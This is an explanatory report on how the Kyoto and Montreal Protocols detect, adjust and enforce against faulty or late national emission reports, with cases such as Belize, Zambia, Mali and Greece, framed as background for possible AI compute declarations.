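# Faulty national reports under the Kyoto and Montreal Protocols, and what the cases suggest for AI compute declarations

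## Two treaties that rely on what states report about themselves

The Kyoto Protocol and the Montreal Protocol are environmental treaties that set numerical limits for states. Kyoto limited the greenhouse gas emissions of developed countries. Montreal limits each country's production and consumption of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A 2016 amendment added limits on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerant gases that replaced many of those chemicals but warm the climate. Under both treaties, each state calculates its own figures and sends them every year to an international secretariat. Reviewers and other governments use those figures to judge whether the state kept within its limit. Some reports are late, missing or wrong, so each treaty has a procedure for dealing with them.

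Several proposed international agreements on AI would rely on compute declarations, in which states report their AI chips and data centres and the capacity of both. Those declarations will contain errors too, and somebody will have to decide what happens to a state that submits a faulty one.

### The Kyoto Protocol

States adopted the Kyoto Protocol in December 1997 as an addition to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), and it came into force on 16 February 2005. Only developed countries, among them Russia and the formerly communist states of eastern Europe, took on binding targets. UNFCCC's *Kyoto Protocol Reference Manual on Accounting of Emissions and Assigned Amount* lists the targets, which include a cut of 8 per cent for most of Europe, no change for Ukraine and a permitted rise of 10 per cent for Iceland, each relative to the country's emissions in a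 base year, usually 1990. A state's target and base-year emissions determined its assigned amount, the total it could emit over the first commitment period, from 2008 to 2012. Emissions are measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent so that methane and other gases can be included in the same total.

States could also trade units, which raised the buyer's assigned amount and lowered the seller's. Only states with eligibility could use Kyoto's trading and project mechanisms, and eligibility depended partly on good reporting. Kyoto's compliance body could therefore take eligibility away from a state whose reports were bad.

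An error in either the base-year figure or the later yearly reports can hide a broken limit. A state with base-year emissions of 100 million tonnes and a target of minus 8 per cent has an assigned amount of 92 million tonnes a year for five years, or 460 million in total. If it emits 94 million a year, its total is 470 million and it has broken its limit. But if its yearly reports leave out a few factories and show 91 million, the reported total is 455 million and the state appears to comply. Overstating the base year as 105 million tonnes would also hide the breach, because it would raise the assigned amount to 483 million, above the true total of 470 million. A base-year error was also harder to undo, because the initial assigned amount stayed fixed for the whole period once the secretariat had recorded it. Reviewers could replace a faulty figure with their own estimate, called an adjustment.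 The rules made that estimate err against the state, so it was low for the base year and high for later years.

States had to report the figures that this arithmetic requires. Each state first sent an initial report, due by the end of 2006 or a year after the treaty took effect for that state, with its emissions from the base year onward and its calculation of the assigned amount. It then had to submit an inventory by 15 April each year, covering its emissions and removals (what forests and soils take up). Inventories were due well after the year they covered, so the first compulsory one for the commitment period, for 2008, was due in April 2010. Each state also had to maintain a registry to track its trading units and a national system, meaning the institutions, legal arrangements and procedures for preparing the inventory.

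An expert review team of international specialists checked every report. If the team found a problem with a mandatory requirement and the state did not fix it during the review, the team could list it as a question of implementation, the treaty's term for a suspected breach. The question then went to the Compliance Committee. A state could also raise a question about itself or another state, but nobody else could. According to the UNFCCC's manual, neither the secretariat nor the committee may open a case on its own initiative.

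The Compliance Committee has two branches. The facilitative branch gives advice and can warn a state that it is heading for a breach. The enforcement branch rules on whether states have met their reporting duties and emission limits, settles disputes over adjustments, and can suspend a state's eligibility and later restore it. The UNFCCC lists twelve enforcement cases involving eleven states, starting with Greece and ending with Liechtenstein, with Ukraine listed twice. It lists only one entry for the facilitative branch, which concerns several developed countries together.

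### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol dates from 1987 and covers named groups of chemicals rather than a whole economy's emissions. For each group, a country's figures for certain past years determine its baseline, and its yearly limit falls from that baseline on a fixed schedule. The limits apply to production and to consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes none of these chemicals therefore calculates its consumption from import licences, invoices and customs entries.

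Every party to the Montreal Protocol must send yearly figures to the Ozone Secretariat, an office of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). These figures are called Article 7 data, after the article that requires them. Developing countries that qualify under Article 5 of the treaty (Article 5 parties) have later phase-out dates and access to funding, but they must report too. By mid-July 2026, 113 parties had sent their data for 2025, according to UNEP's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026). A country that ratifies an amendment has six months to send the figures for its baseline years. Six countries that recently ratified the HFC amendment, including Nepal and Saudi Arabia, had missed that deadline.

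The Montreal Protocol is vulnerable to errors in a state's baseline, just as Kyoto is vulnerable to errors in the base year. In 2026 officials in Belize checked old invoices, packing lists and import licences and found that they had applied the wrong unit conversions to their HFC imports for 2020 to 2022. The corrected baseline was 67 per cent lower than the one on record. Without the correction, Belize could have imported far more than its proper limit while every yearly report showed it in compliance.

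The Secretariat compares the incoming data with the limits and writes to a government when something looks wrong. If the government doesn't answer within about three months, or the matter stays unresolved, the Secretariat reports it to the parties and informs the Implementation Committee. Montreal's Secretariat can therefore start a case, which Kyoto's secretariat could not. UNEP's *Annex IV*, the text of the procedure, provides two other ways to start one. Another state can raise concerns in writing, with supporting information, or a state can report itself and explain why it fell short despite its "best, bona fide efforts".

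According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), the parties agreed the procedure and set up the Implementation Committee at their fourth meeting. They elect ten states to the committee for two-year terms, with regard to geographical balance, and it normally meets twice a year. Its members in July 2026 were Azerbaijan, Benin, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Kenya, Lebanon, Montenegro, the Netherlands, Norway and Saudi Arabia. The parties had struggled to fill the seats, and five remained open until that month, when they held an extraordinary meeting in Bangkok. UNEP records filling the seats as the meeting's only purpose. Because the members are governments, some have cases of their own. The representatives of Azerbaijan and Saudi Arabia left the room while the other members discussed the two countries' missing baseline data.

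The Implementation Committee seeks what its founding text calls an "amicable solution", and it can only make recommendations. The Meeting of the Parties, the assembly of all the treaty's members, makes the decisions. It can declare a state in non-compliance, endorse a plan for its return to compliance, arrange help, or suspend some of its rights under the treaty. The Multilateral Fund, run by a fourteen-member Executive Committee, finances projects in Article 5 parties, and four agencies (UNEP, the UN Development Programme, the UN Industrial Development Organization and the World Bank) carry them out. The Implementation Committee exchanges information with the Fund, so people who see a country's bad data can discuss it with those who pay for its customs training or refrigerant survey.

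### Four ways a report can fail

The committee's meeting of July 2026 dealt with at least one recent example of each kind of faulty report.

The most obvious failure is not reporting at all. Armenia had not sent its report for 2024 when the committee met, so nobody could tell whether it had kept within its limits that year. The committee urged it to report, preferably by 15 September.

A late report leaves the same gap, but only until it arrives. Like Armenia, the Comoros, Iceland and Sao Tome and Principe missed a cut-off of 31 October 2025, and the Meeting of the Parties declared all four in non-compliance with the duty to report. The other three then sent their data, which showed them within their limits, so they had broken only the reporting rule. For some months before that, an outsider could not have told them apart from a country with something to hide.

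A wrong number is harder to notice, because the form is complete and looks like any other. Zambia reported HFC consumption of 857,857 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent against a limit of 699,513, and the parties declared it in breach. In March 2026 the government explained that its data had counted both refrigerant mixtures and the components of those same mixtures. It removed the duplicates, checked the result against the revenue authority's import records, and submitted a new figure that was within the limit. The mistake in Belize would have had the opposite effect, making excess imports look lawful.

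Mali's institutions could not produce reliable numbers. The country reported HFC consumption for 2024 of 1,773,126 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, more than four times its limit of 399,935. It then argued that the baseline behind the limit was wrong, because officials had lacked the money for a survey and the import licensing system had not been fully working in the baseline years. A later survey, which UNEP helped to pay for, produced a baseline 273.5 per cent higher. The only supporting documents Mali could offer were signed declarations from importers; it said that it could not obtain invoices and customs papers because of insecurity in the country since 2012. Mali may have broken its limit, or the limit may have been wrong from the start, and the committee did not have the evidence to decide which. Correcting the form would not help much, since next year's figure depends on many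 of the same records.

The two treaties treat this kind of incapacity differently. Kyoto made the national system a separate duty and a condition of eligibility, so a state could be in breach because of how it prepared its inventory, even before anyone had proved a particular figure wrong. Montreal's nearest equivalent is the duty to license imports and exports of controlled substances. By July 2026, 167 of the 173 parties that had ratified the HFC amendment had told the Secretariat that they had a licensing system in operation. Mali was one of the 167, but UNEP's representative said that parts of Mali's system still needed strengthening.

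All of these failures can happen without anyone lying, but a figure that officials know is false can look exactly like an honest mistake on paper. The error in Belize favoured Belize, but the government found it and asked for a lower baseline, which is evidence against bad faith. Mali's request for a higher baseline is harder to interpret because the change would help the country. The committee made no accusation and asked for better documents.

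Montreal's procedure gives the committee few ways to catch a state that lies in its reports. The committee can gather information inside a country only at that country's invitation, and a Secretariat official told the July meeting that, as far as he was aware, it had never done so. Evidence that a report is false usually has to come from another source, such as atmospheric measurements. The parties have asked their scientific panels to analyse what UNEP describes as a discrepancy between reported emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, and the emissions that such measurements imply. Even a large discrepancy of this kind shows only that some figures are wrong, not that anyone misreported them deliberately.

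### The two treaties in 2026

Kyoto's procedure is nearly over. The second and last commitment period covered 2013 to 2020, and its reporting and review ended in June 2024, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Emission reductions under Kyoto Protocol pave way for increased ambition*, which puts the participating countries' emissions at an average of 22 per cent below 1990 levels. UN Climate Change's *A pivotal year for the Kyoto Protocol and Paris Agreement compliance mechanisms* (2025) reports that the enforcement branch resolved its last question of implementation in September 2025 and that the Compliance Committee saw no need to schedule further meetings. UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2026) records that the parties postponed a decision on the future of the committee, which still formally exists, until November 2026. They also set 31 March 2026 as the closing date for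 the transaction log, the system that checked every trade in Kyoto units.

Montreal's procedure, by contrast, is in full use, and much of its work now concerns HFCs, including the baseline requests from Armenia, Belize, Mali and Somalia. In late 2025 the parties suspended trade with the Democratic People's Republic of Korea in hydrochlorofluorocarbons, an older group of refrigerants, based on production and consumption figures that the country itself had reported. This was the first time they had used the most severe category on their list of measures. The committee's latest recommendations go to the next Meeting of the Parties, scheduled for 2 to 6 November 2026 in Kigali (UNEP, *Draft decisions for consideration by the Thirty-Eighth Meeting of the Parties*, 2026).

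## How Kyoto reviewers test an inventory and replace a wrong figure

Officials calculate most of the figures in a greenhouse gas inventory because they cannot measure every source directly. They multiply a measure of some activity, such as tonnes of coal burned or the number of dairy cattle, by an emission factor, the amount of gas released per unit of that activity. The national total is the sum of many such products. A reviewer who doubts a figure can therefore check the activity data, the emission factor and the method separately, and can sometimes correct one without changing the others.

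The rules for reviewing and correcting inventories come from four decisions that Kyoto's member states adopted at their first meeting, in Montreal in late 2005. Decision 19/CMP.1 covers national systems, 20/CMP.1 covers adjustments, and 22/CMP.1 covers review. Decision 15/CMP.1 covers what states must report and sets the numerical tests for a failed inventory. The account below follows the 2005 versions because the requirements for the second commitment period generally build on those of the first, according to UNFCCC's *Greenhouse gas inventories and additional information submitted by Parties*.

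All four decisions rely on technical guidelines that set out acceptable methods for estimating each source of emissions. The guidelines come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body. Kyoto's reviewers treat a figure as faulty if it is missing or if the state did not follow those methods. They can judge only indirectly whether it matches actual emissions.

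### What a national system must do

Each state had to have its national system running by the end of 2006, a year before the commitment period began. Governments could organise the work as they liked, as long as the system performed certain functions. Under decision 19/CMP.1, one national body must have overall responsibility for the inventory, and the state must make that body's address available. The state must also define the roles of the ministries, statistical offices and other bodies that supply data, and make legal and procedural arrangements to support those roles. It must have enough capacity, including technically competent staff, to do the work on time. It also needs a process for officially approving the inventory before submission and for answering the reviewers afterwards.

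When preparing the inventory, officials must also identify the key source categories, those that significantly affect the size or trend of the national total, and collect enough data to support their methods. They must estimate the uncertainty of each category and of the whole inventory, write a quality plan, and carry out general quality control, which consists of routine checks on data, calculations and documentation during preparation.

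The archive allows an outsider to repeat the calculation. It must hold the emission factors and activity data in full detail, documents showing how officials produced and combined them, and records of internal checks and earlier reviews. The state must give expert review teams access to all the archived information behind the inventory and answer their questions promptly.

The UNFCCC distinguishes between what a state "shall" do and what it "should" do. A state "shall" name a responsible body, check the data and keep the archive, and if it neglects these duties it can end up before the Compliance Committee. It "should" also have the inventory reviewed before submission by people who took no part in preparing it, preferably an independent third party. If it doesn't, the Kyoto reviewers can only recommend an improvement.

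Review teams examined each national system thoroughly once, during an initial review that included a visit to the country. They interviewed staff, read records, and tested the archive by asking for the papers on a sample of source categories. The team had six weeks after the visit to notify the state of any problems, and the state had six weeks to reply. In later years, reviewers examined the system again only if the state reported a significant change or the team found a problem. Under the UNFCCC's reporting guidelines, states had to describe changes every year and explain in their periodic national communications any function they had not performed. If a small inventory office slowly lost its experienced staff, reviewers might not notice until the state reported it or the inventory got worse.

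### From submission to final report

The secretariat picks the members of each expert review team from a roster of specialists, most of them nominated by governments. Members serve in a personal capacity, and none may be a national of the state under review or have been nominated or funded by it. Two lead reviewers run the team, one from a developed country with a Kyoto target and the other from a country without one. The same group may not review the same state two years running. Teams must also refrain from political judgement.

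Reviewers checked each state's base-year inventory once, before the commitment period. They then reviewed its inventories annually, normally from documents, and had to visit the state at least once during the period. They could ask for an extra visit if they saw signs of a problem in the documents, but every visit required the state's consent.

Most of the deadlines in decision 22/CMP.1 run from the inventory's due date. The table applies them to the inventory for 2008 and assumes that everyone used all the time available.

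| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| State submits its inventory | Due 15 April | 15 April 2010 |
| Team drafts a status report after the initial check | 4 weeks from submission | 13 May 2010 |
| State corrects or comments on the draft | 6 weeks from the due date | 27 May 2010 |
| Team completes the status report | 10 weeks from the due date | 24 June 2010 |
| Team sends its list of potential problems | 25 weeks from the due date | 7 October 2010 |
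| State replies and may offer revised estimates | 6 weeks | 18 November 2010 |
| Team drafts the review report, with any adjustments | 8 weeks | 13 January 2011 |
| State comments and accepts or rejects the adjustments | 4 weeks | 10 February 2011 |
| Team completes the final report | 4 weeks | 10 March 2011 |

The steps add up to 47 weeks, and the whole review must finish within a year. States whose language is not an official language of the United Nations can receive four more weeks for comments. Even when everyone kept to the timetable, the final report on 2008 emissions could appear more than two years after the end of that year.

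The initial check looks for failures that take little expertise to find. With the secretariat's help, the team checks whether the inventory arrived, whether it is in the right format, whether any source or gas is missing, and how often the state entered "not estimated" instead of a number. A state that submits late has less time to comment on the draft status report, but a delay by the reviewers does not shorten that time.

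In the individual review, the team compares the figures with the state's earlier submissions and, where feasible, with authoritative outside sources. It also checks whether officials chose suitable methods and emission factors and dealt with the issues earlier reviewers raised. The UNFCCC sorts problems into five categories: transparency, consistency over time, comparability with other countries, completeness and accuracy. For instance, poor documentation is a transparency problem, and a missing gas is a completeness problem.

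The state must show that its figures are sound. If it does not provide the information reviewers need to check an estimate, they must assume that the estimate did not follow the IPCC methods. A state may mark data as confidential, including commercial secrets, and explain the legal basis for protecting them. It must still hand them over, in accordance with its domestic law, once the review team has promised to keep them confidential. Reviewers remain bound by this duty after they leave the team.

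When the team sends its list of potential problems, it must explain why it thinks an adjustment is necessary and advise the state on how to avoid one. The state then has six weeks to respond. If it supplies an acceptable revised estimate, that estimate stands and the team makes no adjustment. Otherwise, the team calculates an adjustment, consults the state and includes the result in the draft report. A state that doesn't respond by the deadline counts as accepting the adjustment. If the state objects, the team forwards the objection with its own recommendation to the Compliance Committee, which settles the dispute.

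If a problem with a mandatory requirement is unresolved after these steps and affects the state's fulfilment of its commitments, the team lists it in the final report as a question of implementation. The enforcement branch can then open a hearing on it. Unresolved problems with optional requirements also appear in the report, but they don't start a case. The secretariat publishes every final report with the state's written comments and forwards it to the committee.

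### How reviewers calculate an adjustment

Decision 20/CMP.1 allows an adjustment only where inventory data are incomplete or the state prepared them inconsistently with IPCC methods. Documentation too thin for anyone to assess the estimate may also qualify. Emissions reported under the wrong heading need no adjustment if moving them would leave the total unchanged. The review team should replace as little as possible. If only the emission factor is wrong, the team keeps the state's activity data and changes the factor.

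The team then chooses among five basic methods, in this order of priority:

1. The simplest IPCC calculation, known as tier 1, which multiplies activity data by a standard emission factor.
2. Extrapolation from the state's own figures for other years, if these form a consistent series.
3. Extrapolation or interpolation with the help of a "driver", a better-known quantity that moves with the emissions, such as population, gross domestic product or the number of wells drilled.
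4. Correlation with another gas or category in the same inventory. Reviewers can estimate methane from burning fuel, for example, if they know the carbon dioxide from the same fuel.
5. The average emission rate, per unit of some driver, in a group of comparable countries.

Reviewers need not follow the order strictly. If the state has a good series of estimates with no more than two years missing, UNFCCC regards simple extrapolation as the most appropriate method. In exceptional cases a team may use a method outside the list, but it must justify the choice in its report. For the fifth method, the comparison group may include only countries whose own corresponding data have passed review without adjustment. Reviewers prefer national data, unless those data caused the problem, and turn next to international sources. They have only eight weeks, so they should not spend much time looking for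 national data that the state has not given them.

Next the team multiplies its estimate by a conservativeness factor, which makes the adjustment err against the state. The size of the factor depends on how uncertain estimates of that kind usually are:

| Uncertainty of the estimate | Value assigned | Factor for base-year emissions | Factor for emissions in a commitment year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 7% | 0.98 | 1.02 |
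| Over 10%, up to 30% | 20% | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| Over 30%, up to 50% | 40% | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| Over 50%, up to 100% | 75% | 0.82 | 1.21 |
| Over 100% | 150% | 0.73 | 1.37 |

For removals by forests and soils the two columns change places, because a state gains by overstating removals in a commitment year.

The factors come from a log-normal distribution, a lopsided bell curve suited to quantities that cannot fall below zero. The base-year factor corresponds to the 25th percentile and the commitment-year factor to the 75th. If *u* is the assigned uncertainty, written as a fraction, the following formula reproduces the right-hand column:

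factor = (1 + *u*)^0.344

The exponent is 0.674 divided by 1.96, which are the distances, in standard deviations, from the middle of a normal distribution to its 75th percentile and to the upper end of its 95 per cent range. With an uncertainty of 150 per cent, the formula gives 2.5 to the power of 0.344, or 1.37. If the distribution is right, there is still a one in four chance that true emissions are higher than the adjusted figure, so the adjustment is unfavourable to the state but is not the worst case. The base-year factor is one divided by 1.37, or 0.73.

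Carbon dioxide emissions are usually easier to estimate than those of other gases because they depend closely on the amount of fuel burned. Reviewers multiply an adjusted emission factor for carbon dioxide from power stations by 1.02. The multiplier is 1.12 for methane from livestock digestion and 1.37 for an estimate of nitrous oxide from farm soils. A team that considers the standard multiplier too lenient or much too harsh in a particular case may depart from it, again giving its reasons in the report.

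Adjustments can only make a state's position worse. Reviewers will not lower a commitment-year figure that overstates emissions or raise a base-year figure that is too low. This removes a possible temptation to leave a difficult category blank and hope the reviewers estimate it generously. The UNFCCC describes adjustments as an incentive to provide complete and accurate inventories, and says they do not replace the state's own duty to estimate its emissions.

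A state could replace an adjustment for a commitment year by providing a better estimate by the time it submitted its inventory for 2012. A review team had to accept the new figure, and if the team refused, the Compliance Committee decided. Until a new figure was accepted, the accounts used the adjusted one, though the secretariat's database also kept the original, according to the UNFCCC's manual.

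Base-year adjustments became permanent once the assigned amount was fixed, and they could lower that amount considerably. Suppose a state has a target of minus 8 per cent and reports base-year emissions of 100 million tonnes (Mt), of which 14 Mt come from one category. Reviewers find the method faulty and calculate 10 Mt instead. With the mildest factor, the category becomes 9.8 Mt and the assigned amount for the five years falls from 460 Mt to about 441 Mt. With the harshest factor, the category becomes 7.3 Mt and the assigned amount falls to about 429 Mt.

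### The tests for failing the inventory requirement

An adjustment corrects the accounts but does not by itself make the state ineligible for emissions trading. Paragraph 3 of Decision 15/CMP.1 sets five tests for whether a state's inventory is too late, incomplete or inaccurate to meet the eligibility requirement. A state that fails any one of them fails the requirement.

First, a state fails if it does not submit its inventory within six weeks after the due date. A state whose inventory is due on 15 April must therefore submit it by 27 May.

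The second test covers missing categories. A state fails if it leaves out a source that made up at least 7 per cent of its emissions in the last reviewed inventory to include an estimate for that source. Because the comparison uses an earlier inventory, reviewers can apply the test during the initial check, before anyone has estimated the missing figure. The UNFCCC's draft text for the second commitment period kept the limit at 7 per cent and updated the reference to the IPCC guidelines.

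The third test concerns the size of adjustments in one year. The team adds up the inventory with its adjustments and calculates how far the result exceeds the total that the state submitted:

excess = (adjusted total − submitted total) ÷ submitted total × 100

A state fails if the excess is more than 7 per cent in any year of the commitment period. Adjustments to the base year do not count here.

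Under the fourth test, the team adds the excess percentages for all the years reviewed so far, and the state fails if the sum is greater than 20. Over a five-year period, that is an average of more than 4 per cent a year. A state with an excess of 6.9 per cent every year would pass the single-year test each time but fail the cumulative test in the third year, when the sum reached 20.7.

The last test covers repeated adjustments to the same key source category. Reviewers must record how many earlier reviews adjusted the category for the same problem and the category's share of national emissions. If a state recalculates several years at once and the team adjusts them all in one review, only the adjustment for the inventory year under review counts towards this test.

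Forests and land use fall outside these totals and have a separate rule. A state may not issue removal units, the credits for carbon that forests and soils take up, for an activity in a year when the adjustment to that activity exceeds 9 per cent. To calculate this percentage, reviewers divide the change in the net figure by the sum of the activity's submitted components, ignoring plus and minus signs, and multiply the result by 0.18, roughly the average share of land use in developed countries' emissions. The state therefore loses the credits only if the change is more than half the sum of the components. The penalty applies only to the activity with the bad data, whereas failing one of the five main tests puts the state's whole access to trading at risk.

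### A worked example

Suppose a state submits an inventory of 100 Mt for a year of the commitment period, including 10 Mt from one category. Reviewers find that officials used an unsuitable method for that category, and the state offers no acceptable correction. The IPCC default method gives 14 Mt for the category.

If the category is carbon dioxide from power stations and only the emission factor was wrong, the conservativeness factor is 1.02. The adjusted category is 14 × 1.02 = 14.28 Mt, and the national total rises to 104.28 Mt. The excess is 4.28 per cent, so the state passes the single-year test.

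If the category is nitrous oxide from farm soils and the team replaces the whole estimate, the factor is 1.37. The adjusted category is then 14 × 1.37 = 19.18 Mt, which brings the total to 109.18 Mt. This exceeds the reported total by 9.18 per cent, so the state fails the test.

The next table gives the results for all five factors. The last column assumes that the error and the numbers stay the same every year and that the state never replaces the adjustments. It does not include the test for repeated adjustment of a key category, which the state could fail earlier.

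| Factor | Adjusted category | Adjusted total | Excess | Year in which the running sum passes 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 14.28 Mt | 104.28 Mt | 4.28% | Fifth |
| 1.06 | 14.84 Mt | 104.84 Mt | 4.84% | Fifth |
| 1.12 | 15.68 Mt | 105.68 Mt | 5.68% | Fourth |
| 1.21 | 16.94 Mt | 106.94 Mt | 6.94% | Third |
| 1.37 | 19.18 Mt | 109.18 Mt | 9.18% | Third |

Without the factor, the excess is 4 per cent in every row. Only the highest factor takes the state over 7 per cent in a single year, so whether it fails at once depends on how uncertain the science of that category is. One argument for this is that a wide plausible range gives a state more room to choose a flattering number, and the factor removes the benefit of doing so. But it also means that when two governments' figures differ from the default estimate by the same 4 Mt, the one with the harder measuring task can be treated much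 more harshly.

The result changes if the state omits the category, which reduces its submitted total to 90 Mt. If the category made up 10 per cent of emissions in the last reviewed inventory, the state fails the missing-category test, however small the eventual adjustment. If the category made up only 6 per cent, the state would pass that test and reviewers would then calculate an adjustment. If the other sources came to 94 Mt and the default method gave 6 Mt for the missing one, a factor of 1.06 would produce an excess of 6.8 per cent and a factor of 1.12 an excess of 7.1 per cent.

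### Size, repetition and motive

The review team would reach the same adjusted figure and compare it with the same limits whether the state's officials had used an outdated emission factor or had known that 14 Mt was the better estimate and reported 10 Mt anyway. None of the five headings for problems is about dishonesty, and a team that accused a government of lying would come close to the political judgement it is supposed to avoid.

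The procedure is workable because reviewers don't have to prove intent. Specialists with access to an archive can show that a method departs from the guidelines, but they could rarely prove what a minister or statistician intended. A state can't avoid an adjustment by saying its mistake was honest, and it can accept one without admitting to more than a poor method. Adjustments later featured in the cases of Slovakia and Kazakhstan.

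The drawback is that a modest deliberate understatement carries little extra risk. A government that reviewers catch in October can send a corrected estimate within six weeks and avoid any adjustment. If it refuses, and stays below the limits, it ends up with a figure somewhat higher than the reviewers' best estimate. An honest government with a small, overworked inventory office, however, can fail outright by submitting seven weeks late. Repeated adjustment comes closest to evidence of a state's attitude, because by then the state has received advice on the problem and not fixed it. But a state that is unable to produce the data will show the same pattern as one that is unwilling to.

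The reviewers' outside evidence has a weakness too, since it can come from the country under review. The UNFCCC's criteria for international data sources favour bodies such as the International Energy Agency and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, as well as data that countries generated through their own national statistics. Comparing an inventory with such sources can show where it disagrees with the country's energy or farm statistics, but it can't reveal a false figure that appears in both.

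## How the enforcement branch decides, and the case of Greece

An expert review team can list a question of implementation in its report, but only the enforcement branch can declare a state non-compliant. In *Holding Countries to Account*, Oberthür and Lefeber (2010) describe four layers of rules that govern the branch's work: an article of the Protocol that called for a compliance procedure, the procedure itself (decision 27/CMP.1 of December 2005), more detailed rules of procedure, and the Compliance Committee's own working arrangements. Both were members of the branch and voted on opposite sides in April 2008, when it decided its first case, against Greece.

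### Members and votes

The branch has ten members, each with an alternate. Each of the United Nations' five regional groups supplies one member, the small island states supply one, and developed and developing countries supply two more each. All members need legal experience, and they serve in a personal capacity, whereas the members of Montreal's Implementation Committee are governments. Terms last four years, and nobody may serve more than two in a row.

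Members must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a decision needs three-quarters of the votes cast, as well as a majority among the developed-country members and a majority among the developing-country members. In practice this double majority protects the smaller group. If all ten members vote and four of them come from developed countries, two of those four can block a decision that the other eight support, because two out of four is not a majority. Three of the six developing-country members could block a decision even without the double majority, because the other seven votes would fall short of three-quarters.

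### From question to final decision

Questions come from review teams or from states, and a state that raises one about another state must provide corroborating information. The committee's bureau, which consists of the chairs and vice-chairs of both branches, passes each question to the branch with the right mandate. The enforcement branch then screens the questions it receives. Under the UNFCCC's text, a question must be supported by sufficient information, must concern a requirement of the Protocol, and must not be trivial or ill-founded. A question that a state raises about itself is exempt from this test. If the branch drops a question at this stage, the secretariat publishes the decision.

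If the branch goes ahead, it must tell the state what the question is and what information the question is based on. The state can reply in writing, ask for a hearing and bring its own experts. Hearings are public unless the branch decides otherwise, but the state cannot attend the members' deliberations. The branch can also take expert advice, and intergovernmental and non-governmental organisations may send it factual and technical information. Nobody acts as prosecutor, so the members have to find the weak points in the state's account themselves.

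After the hearing, the branch either drops the question or adopts a preliminary finding of non-compliance, with reasons. The state then has a second chance to reply in writing. If it does not reply, the branch confirms the finding.

The enforcement branch has two timetables. It uses the expedited one whenever a question affects a state's eligibility, since otherwise a state with unreliable records could keep trading for most of a year while its case continued. The table shows both timetables and the dates of the Greek case.

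| Step | Ordinary time limit | Expedited time limit | Greece, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch screens the question | 3 weeks from receipt | 2 weeks from receipt | 22 January |
| State asks for a hearing | 10 weeks from notice | 2 weeks from notice | 11 February |
| State sends a written submission | 10 weeks from notice | 4 weeks from notice | 26 February |
| Hearing | 4 weeks from the request or submission, whichever is later | 2 weeks from the request or submission, whichever is later | 4 and 5 March |
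| Preliminary finding | 4 weeks from the hearing | 6 weeks from notice or 2 weeks from the hearing, whichever is shorter | 6 March |
| State sends a further submission | 10 weeks from notice of the finding | 4 weeks from notice of the finding | 8 April |
| Final decision | 4 weeks from the further submission | 2 weeks from the further submission | 17 April |

The ordinary steps can take up to 35 weeks and the expedited steps up to 14, not counting the days needed to allocate the question and deliver notices. The Greek case took 108 days, or a little over 15 weeks, from when the committee received the question.

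At any point the enforcement branch may refer a question to the facilitative branch, which can help a state find money or technology. But the facilitative branch's specific mandate to give early warnings about national systems and inventories applied only until the commitment period began on 1 January 2008. The committee received the question about Greece on 31 December 2007.

A state can appeal only against a decision about its emission limit, and only on the ground that the branch denied it due process. It has 45 days to appeal to the meeting of all Kyoto's member states, and the branch's decision stands while the appeal is pending. Three-quarters of the states voting must agree to override the decision, and they can then only send the case back to the branch. Croatia later appealed in a dispute over its assigned amount, but Greece could not because its case concerned reporting. A state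 in Greece's position can send written comments on the final decision, and the committee prints the comments in its annual report.

### What the branch may weigh under section XV

Section XV of the decision sets the consequences of a breach. Paragraph 1 covers breaches of the duties to maintain a national system, to use accepted methods, and to report emissions and trading units correctly. The branch must declare the state non-compliant and demand a plan, "taking into account the cause, type, degree and frequency of the non-compliance". The state has three months to submit the plan, or longer if the branch agrees. The plan must analyse the causes of the breach, list remedies, and give a timetable of no more than twelve months. The state must then report regularly on its progress.

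Under paragraph 4, the branch "shall suspend" a state's eligibility if the state fails even one of the eligibility requirements. The paragraph has no such list of factors.

A defective national system triggers both paragraphs. Once the branch finds such a defect, suspension follows whether the cause was fraud, neglect or a badly timed change of staff. The factors in paragraph 1 apply only to the milder consequences, the declaration and the plan. Because the text joins these two with "and", the more natural reading is that the branch must impose both and can only vary how demanding the plan is and how much time it allows. A lawyer could still argue that the branch may skip the declaration for a small first offence.

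Paragraph 5 covers states that exceed their emission limits. Such a state first has until the hundredth day after the date set for completing the last review to buy units from other states. If it is still over the limit, the branch deducts 1.3 tonnes from its next assigned amount for every excess tonne. A state that emitted 470 million tonnes against an assigned amount of 460 million would lose 13 million tonnes. The over-limit state must also submit a plan, and it loses the right to sell units through emissions trading.

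Overshooting a limit is in one respect treated more leniently than bad reporting. A state that overshoots can still buy units, while a state with a defective national system can neither buy nor sell through any of the three trading and project mechanisms. Suspension under paragraph 4 even shuts a state out of the grace period. A government with poor records could therefore be unable to buy the units it needed to meet its limit. This makes some sense, because nobody can tell how many units a state needs if its emission figures are unreliable.

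Section XV does not mention good faith. Under Montreal's procedure, a state can explain that it fell short despite its best efforts, and the nearest equivalent in Section XV is the word "cause" in paragraph 1. A government that has tried hard to comply can still benefit at other points. Reviewers can accept its correction before they finish their report. The enforcement branch can screen out a trivial question, refer the case to the facilitative branch, or decide that the state has repaired the defect in time. After a suspension, the branch can restore eligibility quickly. Most of these options depend on how serious the defect is and whether it still exists, so good faith helps a state mainly by leading it to fix the problem sooner.

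Reviewers have the most freedom, because the branch normally sees only the problems they choose to list. Zahar, in a chapter on the committee, says reviewers have broad discretion over what to report. He also observes that most enforcement cases involved faults in the design of institutions, which the states soon fixed.

Whether a late report leads to enforcement also depends on the type of report. According to the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2008), Luxembourg had still not sent its fourth national communication, a periodic report on climate policy, nearly three years after the deadline. The committee noted this "with increasing concern" but took no enforcement action. The missing information fell under a paragraph of the Protocol outside the enforcement branch's mandate. In the same period, Greece submitted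 one inventory seven months late and lost its eligibility, though lateness was only part of the case against it.

### Greece changes contractors

Greece was reorganizing its national system when reviewers examined it in 2007. The National Observatory of Athens had done the technical work on the inventory under contract to the environment ministry. The ministry took over that work in the first half of 2007, and by the beginning of 2008 it had contracted part of the work to the National Technical University of Athens. The ministry kept overall responsibility throughout.

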